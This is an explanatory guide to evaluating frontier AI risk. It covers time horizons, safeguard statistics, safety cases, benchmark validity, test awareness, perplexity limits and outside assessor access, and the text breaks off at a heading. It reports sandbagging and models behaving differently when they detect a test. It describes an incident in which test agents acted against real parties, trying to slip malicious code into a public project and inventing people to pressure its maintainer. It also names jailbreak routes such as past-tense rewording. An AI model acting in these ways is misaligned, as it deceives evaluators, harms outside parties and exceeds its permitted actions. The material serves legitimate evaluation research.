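Long agent tasks test what the model can do without help. For example, it might be given a foothold in a copy of a company's network and have to find and remove a particular file. This shows whether it can carry out a series of steps and recover from mistakes, which short exercises can't show. Testers also need a measure of how hard such tasks are, and the best known is now METR's time horizon.

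### How a time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times less when it succeeds. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

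1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark.
2. It pays experienced professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.
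4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of k. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The model would then succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks would have to be under ten minutes long. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could swing the result.

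A model's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A criminal who can retry would eventually complete many of the tasks with mixed results.

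In early 2025 the leading models had horizons of up to about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At the newer rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

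Some steps on this scale are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

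In the case of the extortion gang, success on week-long tasks suggests that a model could do long stretches of technical work unaided, but it doesn't mean that the model would get through a real company's network. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. A real network also has defenders who may notice the intruder.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

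METR's earlier tasks became too easy. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. When a model can do nearly every task, few remain to show where its limit lies. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the estimate for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

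The November update added much longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

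A computer can't score all the work that matters. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But METR has few such tasks and needs people to score them, so it can't yet fit a reliable trend.

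Results from ordinary work support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. The writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that Naam calculated horizons of nine to 16 minutes for real tasks at 80% success, while extrapolations from METR's chart were more than 30 times higher. The two sets of tasks differ so much that neither figure refutes the other. An assessor should use METR's horizon for well-defined technical work, and test separately for the parts of a crime that depend on judgement, such as choosing a victim or negotiating a ransom.

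### Test the safeguards

Testers next switch the safeguards back on. These may include training the model to refuse criminal requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious accounts. Testers should examine the safeguards separately and together, because a filter may block a request that the model fails to refuse. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can remove the filters and often undo the training, so the assessment has to rest mainly on what the model can do without safeguards.

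Automated tests send the model thousands of known attacks and count how many work. They are cheap and give a failure rate that the developer can compare across versions. Human experts try to invent new attacks, and the time they need is a rough guide to how much skill a criminal would need. Testers should also count how many legitimate requests the safeguards block, since network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

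Suppose testers make 300 attempts and the safeguards stop every one. As with 300 clean tests of an application, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. To get that limit at 95% confidence, call the chance that any one attempt succeeds p, set the chance of 300 unsuccessful attempts in a row, (1 − p)^300, equal to 5%, and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. If one of the original 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would have risen to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million attempts, all unsuccessful. At one attempt a minute, that would take a person 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. Software can make three million short requests, but nobody will run three million attempts at a task that takes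 a model hours.

A safeguard that fails 1% of the time gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. A criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, ten million harmful requests a year would produce about ten successes.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what criminals will do. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less information than 300 different attacks. Criminals search for a method that works and may then share it, so one good trick can raise the failure rate close to 100% for everyone who knows it. The automated tests show how well the safeguards work against familiar attacks, but only a search for new ones by skilled people (or, increasingly, capable models) can show how hard such a trick is to find.

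Small samples cause the same problem in capability tests. If a model fails a task in all six runs, its true chance of success could still be as high as 39% at the same level of confidence, so six failures are not good evidence that it can't do the task.

### Estimate the risk that remains

The assessor can now put the pieces together, although some of the numbers will be guesses. Suppose attacks on businesses cost $200 billion a year and gangs responsible for a tenth of that damage would use the new model. Without safeguards it would let them do 30% more damage, and the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the increase. The extra damage is then

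$200 billion × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = $1.2 billion a year

Without the safeguards, the added damage would be $6 billion. If instead the gangs responsible for 30% of the damage use the model, it makes them 50% more harmful, and the safeguards prevent only half of the increase, the added damage would be $15 billion. Both sets of inputs are invented and neither is obviously unreasonable, but they give results on opposite sides of a $10 billion threshold.

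Capability tests and controlled trials give some idea of how much the model would help criminals, and safeguard tests give some idea of how much of that help they would get. Assessors have to ask people who study criminals how many gangs would adopt the model, because the tests and trials don't measure that. Assessors should give a range for each input and show which one changes the answer most, because another test or a better survey of that input would be worth the money.

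Assessors also have to decide what to compare the release with. If criminals can already get almost the same help from another model, this release adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for one release, but if every developer uses it, the small increases can add up. The same model may also help companies find and repair flaws. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that AI's overall effect on cybercrime could be positive, but point out that small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may benefit less than large enterprises. Assessors who subtract the gains from the losses should therefore show who gains and who loses.

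After release, the developer can check its estimate against signs of actual use. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware, following discussions on criminal forums and tracking changes in whom fraud operations hire. If scam centres started replacing staff with software, their hiring would probably reveal it long before the worldwide total did.

### Write the argument for release

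A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. A safety case for an AI model connects the test results to the decision to release it. In the cybercrime example, the main claim might be that offering the model through the developer's own service will add less than $10 billion a year to the damage. That claim could rest on four smaller ones.

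1. The routes to harm that the assessors examined cover most of the plausible damage. The evidence is the baseline, divided by type of crime, and a review by outside experts.
2. Without safeguards, the model would let gangs do at most 30% more damage. The evidence comes from a controlled trial and long agent tasks.
3. The safeguards prevent at least four-fifths of that increase. The evidence comes from automated attacks and expert red-teaming.
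4. If the second or third claim is wrong, the developer will find out quickly and can restrict access. The evidence is a record of how fast it has detected and stopped misuse before.

A critic can find the weak points in a case set out this way more easily than in a pile of test results. The second claim is weak if the people in the trial were students with no criminal experience, and the third is weak if the red team had only a week. A developer could once rely mostly on showing that its model wasn't good enough at hacking to matter, which required little evidence about safeguards. As models improve, the case depends more on the third and fourth claims, which are harder to support because criminals will adapt.

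The case should also list the changes that would reopen it, including a new version of the model, more powerful tools, a decision to publish the weights or a widely shared way to bypass the filters. Someone with no stake in the release should try to refute the case, because the developer usually writes it and wants to release the model, and because even a well-organised argument can omit the method criminals eventually use.

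### What the tests already do well

These methods are good at finding faults and at showing that a capability exists. If a tester gets the model to write working malware, the log is evidence of the fault, and the developer can repair the safeguard and run the same attack again. Failed attempts, however many, can't quite prove that a model lacks a capability, but one verified break-in on a realistic practice network shows that it can break in at least sometimes.

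Tests are also good for comparing versions of a model, because many errors affect both versions alike. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the uncertainty about human times could more than double or more than halve a model's horizon, but it changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. A developer can therefore find out fairly dependably whether its new model is better at hacking than the last one by giving both the same tasks, tools and number of attempts.

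METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a third-party assessment of a different danger, that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR had extensive access to Anthropic and compared the recent pace of improvement in its models with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress since then has been about twice as fast, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to three times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The cause is harder to establish than the change of pace, and much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

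## Where assessments of general-purpose models fail

An assessor can take all these steps carefully and still be wrong about how a model will behave once millions of people use it. Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour afterwards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap to three weaknesses: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after, high scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and nobody can foresee every way a model might fail.

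Good safeguards could make up for weak tests, but there is little evidence on whether they do. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models and what they will do if one proves dangerous. Most of these frameworks are too new to have a track record, and no standard outside audit checks whether companies follow them. Few organisations report incidents systematically either, so nobody can count the harms a safeguard prevented or let through. Bengio and colleagues also cite research on earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies kept some promises much better than others.

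### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of what the test is meant to measure. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model answers grade-school maths word problems, and a program counts the answers that exactly match the key. A model that had the problems in its training data could score well without much reasoning, while another could lose marks for writing "twelve" where the key has "12".

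*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 specialists answering the same set of questions about each. About a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested. For example, people disagree about whether a frank answer to a question about drugs is "harmless", so two benchmarks of harmlessness could rank the same models in opposite orders.

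Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter drew partly on whatever data was at hand, and another 12% used only such data. Convenient data can hide a model's weaknesses. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

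Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so a two-point lead on such a benchmark may be due to chance.

These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers published academic benchmarks up to 2024 and excludes developers' private tests for dangerous capabilities. Private tests can have the same faults. For example, a multiple-choice virology quiz measures what a model can recall or guess, but a developer may report the score under "biological weapons".

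Better design can fix much of this. Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers precisely define the ability being tested, choose questions that represent it, and measure incidental skills separately. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, the tester can check whether the model can produce that format and let it retry. Someone reading a test report can ask how else a model could have got the score.

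### Results that depend on the tester's effort

Even a valid test measures the model together with the tester's prompts, software tools and computing budget. Specialists call getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation". It affects results enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three benchmarks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The low-elicitation forecast assumes that nobody has optimised the agent or given it extra computing power while it works.

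The number of attempts alone can change an assessment's conclusion. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each try, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while a criminal who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts also get cheaper as the price of computing falls.

Red-teaming results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results at all. In experiments, models have also performed worse on tests than in other settings, which is called sandbagging, and more effort by the tester won't necessarily overcome it.

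For these reasons, a poor score is weak evidence that a model is safe. A good score shows that a model can do at least that much, but a decision to release it requires an upper limit on what it can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that the leading developers justify releases partly by pointing to an upper limit on the risk. Tests can supply that limit while models fail tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones, but not once a model passes nearly everything, as is happening with the tasks behind METR's time horizons. The essay suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. These would leave room to measure stronger models, but a failure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

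Testers can at least report how hard they tried. A useful report gives the prompts, tools, number of attempts and cost, and shows how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, it doesn't show the most the model can do.

### More uses than anyone can test

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models refused a harmful request but complied when testers put it in the past tense. Requests in languages that are rare in the training data can also get past safeguards. A developer could add both to its tests, but users would find other gaps. A single request can vary in language, wording, stated purpose, the user's apparent profession and when it comes in the conversation. Ten options for each would produce 100,000 versions.

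Before release, a developer can't randomly sample a model's future uses the way a pollster samples a large, known population, because those uses don't exist yet. The earlier calculation, in which 300 attempts without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, therefore applies only to attempts like those the testers made.

Use after release can reveal failures that the tests missed. Bengio and colleagues report that in one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The practical answer is to release a model to a few users first, monitor what happens and widen access gradually, while companies that build products on the model test their own uses. Some users will still encounter each failure before the developer does, which is tolerable if the failure is a wrong answer about a refund but not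 if it is real help with a weapon.

### High scores that don't carry over

Leading models have beaten experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and biological knowledge, which raised the worry that they could help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge would help beginners at a laboratory bench.

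The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

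Four of the 77 people who could use models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The models usually explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong answers when a task required specific materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of digital tasks, and those with models did better than those without on seven. The paper also reports that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Even so, the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. A beginner may not know what to ask or which answer to trust, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps people, even on tasks that involve no lab work.

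The laboratory trial can't rule out that models help, because so few people finished that it could reliably have detected only a threefold or larger increase in the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. There were also signs of a benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. Their pooled estimate is that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose that analysis after the trial.

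The trial used models from mid-2025, and those on sale now are much more capable, so its results are a poor guide to how much help a beginner would get today. They are still good evidence that written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner.

Benchmarks can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

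The best remedy is to test something closer to the harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes simulations in which novices attempt a long part of a threat scenario with and without a model. Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial, but it took eight weeks, and the results were published about six months after it ended, when developers had already released newer models. Such trials are too slow to run before every release, but they could help assessors interpret cheaper tests by showing roughly how much of a gain on those tests carries over to laboratory work.

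### Models that recognise a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Car testers have a similar worry about software that detects an emissions test and changes how the engine runs, but a model could behave differently under test without anyone deliberately programming it to.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models had become more likely to identify tests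 and to behave differently in them.

A model's ability to tell that it is being tested matters most when assessors want to know what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls tests of this kind "still nascent". AISI gave several models the chance to sabotage safety research while they worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but when AISI asked directly, both could tell tests from real use. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected one.

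Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. If it passes 300 tests, only about 60 of those passes are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 5%, not 1%, and the assessors don't know which 60 passes to count. If it recognises every test, none of its passes are evidence of how it behaves in real use.

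A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so it is pessimistic to assume that it will behave differently. Bad results also remain mostly informative, because a model that does something harmful in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Assessors can make a clean result more informative by using tasks that closely resemble real work, looking for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning and internal activity, and monitoring the model after release. None of these is reliable alone. Models can produce misleading reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues judge that methods for reading internal activity are not robust.

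### When a test reached the outside world

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. They came from a routine test in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a practice network. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent had gone beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

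AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

The test conditions help explain what happened. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nothing was monitoring the runs as they happened.

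The figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. That share isn't a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misconduct, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The faulty prompt doesn't explain all of the misconduct, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

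AISI's early results were mixed, and it could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

Other evaluators have lost control of their test conditions. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests by one evaluation partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Capability testers want realistic conditions and few restrictions, and both make accidents more likely. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, watch tests as they run and check that each task has a legitimate solution. Tighter controls may make tests less realistic, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise.

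### No agreed limit on risk

Even if risk could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable, and mature industries often express that decision as a number. For large airliners, American and European regulators accept a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if it is "extremely improbable", which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

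Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks typically set no numerical limits on risk. Most sort models into tiers such as "High" and "Critical", which they describe in words. Some include other numbers, such as the benchmark scores in the AI company Magic's framework or an amount of damage in dollars. A limit on risk also needs a probability, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage.

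Part of the reason is technical. Flying a new airliner for a billion hours would take one aircraft more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk instead. They measure how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous, and add backups until the calculated probability of disaster is low enough. They can do this because they understand how the parts interact and have records from earlier aircraft. AI researchers can't yet divide a model into parts with known failure rates. A model's risk also depends on criminals who change their methods, and developers may replace the model before anyone has built up a record.

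There is also a political reason. Passengers benefit from flying and accept some of its risk, but much of the possible harm from AI would fall on people who had no say in its release. Companies currently decide for them, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate those decisions before release.

Without a limit on acceptable risk, two competent assessors can agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do. A numerical limit based on guesswork could give false confidence, so a developer that sets one should show the range of estimates behind it. Even so, setting a limit before the tests begin would be useful because it would show how much risk the developer is willing to impose on other people.

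### A dispute over what to measure

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about something more basic: how to measure a model's general ability. Their argument concerned perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

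log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss". Lower perplexity is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and would not pass one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in which Pachocki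 expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be and concedes that "we may not be testing for them today". This is the best argument for the proposal, since a general measure can give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for.

OpenAI also published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so other companies can't easily repeat the measurement.

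Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to relying on it for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Kaplan's argument that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

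Results from OpenAI's models support Anthropic's point about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, also differed little in loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

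The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 100. If the first divides the passage into 125 tokens and the second into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Measuring surprise per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

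A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, two models might each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right and has a perplexity of 1.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.11 because it gave the other nine right answers such a high probability.

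Companies could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would score worse on ordinary text, so it could stay within a perplexity limit. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

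The two companies disagree less than the argument suggests. Pachocki wants perplexity used alongside other measurements, and Kaplan offers to work on shared ones. But the developers don't yet have a common measure of capability that an outside assessor could use, and a measure of harm would be even harder to get.

### What imperfect tests have achieved

Testing can still be useful despite these failures. In 2025, three leading developers released new models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would do so, but under the companies' own frameworks, being unable to rule it out was enough to require precautions.

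The laboratory trial did not rule out a substantial benefit to novices, so it does not show that those precautions were unnecessary. Its results also came out only in February 2026, after the companies had to decide. A false alarm would have meant some extra cost and some refusals of legitimate questions from biologists, while missing a real danger could have been catastrophic. Given that difference, a test that gives too many alarms can still be worth having, provided that somebody acts on them.

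Using several methods also helps assessors find what a single measure would miss. In the laboratory trial, the completion rates alone suggested that models made no difference. The record of intermediate steps suggested that models helped people get further, and the chat logs showed where the advice went wrong. In AISI's cyber test, a score would have shown only how many challenges the agents solved. The unusual network traffic and the transcripts revealed what some of them had done along the way.

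A second or third assessment method adds less if it misses the same capabilities as the first. Suppose three methods each miss 30% of dangerous capabilities. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 3% of those capabilities will escape all three. If all three use short tasks that the model easily recognises as tests, they may miss the same capabilities, and the figure could be close to 30%. An assessor who already has two benchmarks will therefore usually learn more from a trial with people, or from records of real use, than from a third benchmark.

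## Choosing an assessor and deciding how far to rely on the result

The developer controls much of the evidence a good assessment needs, including versions of the model without safeguards, records of real use and notes from the meetings where people decided on a release. An outside assessor's access limits the conclusions it can support. Anyone choosing an assessor should therefore first decide what they need to know, then work out what the assessor would have to see and find out whether the developer will show it.

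### What the assessor needs to see

With black-box access, an assessor can send a model requests and read its replies. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its internal activity as it runs. Grey-box access lies between the two. Access to company records and interviews is separate, because access to a model doesn't show who approved its release. The table matches some common conclusions with the types of access that Brundage and colleagues list.

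| Conclusion | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| The product sometimes does something harmful | An ordinary account |
| The model can't give serious help with an attack, even if its safeguards fail | A version without safeguards, its written reasoning, permission to train it further, and plenty of computing power |
| The safeguards prevent misuse | The version on sale, a way to switch each safeguard on and off, and the company's monitoring records |
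| The model doesn't behave well only when it recognises a test | Its internal activity, earlier versions from training, and logs of its use inside the company |
| The company follows its own safety policy | Records of release decisions, incident reports and interviews with staff |
| The company has no riskier model that it hasn't mentioned | A full account of its computing hardware and what ran on it |

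More access isn't always better. A criminal may split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the company would notice, a tester has to look like any other customer, without special access. The tester may have to break the company's terms of use, and so needs the company to promise beforehand that it won't sue or close the accounts.

Interviews help an assessor compare a policy with what people do. Suppose a policy requires the head of safety to approve every release, and the file for the latest model contains the signature. In an interview, the head of safety might explain that the test results arrived an hour before the launch. The company followed its policy on paper, but the head of safety had too little time to review the results properly before approving the release.

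Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors also need to see a model before it is finished. A company may use a new model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks could arise then. The danger also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A test of the final version would miss both the risks from this early use and the state of the company's controls.

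Even one unpublished document can change what an assessor concludes. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two, with a comment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but its readers couldn't tell how close to two the company's own estimate was.

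The assessor also needs the skill to make use of its access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Apollo Research specialises in deception by models, SecureBio in biological risks, and Transluce in examining what happens inside a model. Few organisations can cover everything, so a client with a broad question should look for a lead assessor that will bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole result.

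### Letting outsiders in safely

Developers have good reasons to be careful. If the weights leaked, anyone could run the model without its safeguards, and a rival could profit from details of how the developer trained it. Assessors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

Most of the ways to protect a company's confidential information during an assessment are old. The assessor can work in the company's offices on the company's laptops, and the two sides can divide the most sensitive material so that no visitor sees all of it. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential data but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

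A newer method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer and the assessor can each check a signed record from the chip showing which program is running. The developer then puts in the model, and the assessor puts in the questions. The program runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share.

OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using its own privacy software, PySyft, and NVIDIA H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the pilot covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, and that the technique needs to become much more efficient before it can handle a leading model. An enclave also suits only tests that can be written in advance. It can't replace an interview, and the assessor still has to confirm that the model inside is the one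 customers use.

### The four assurance levels

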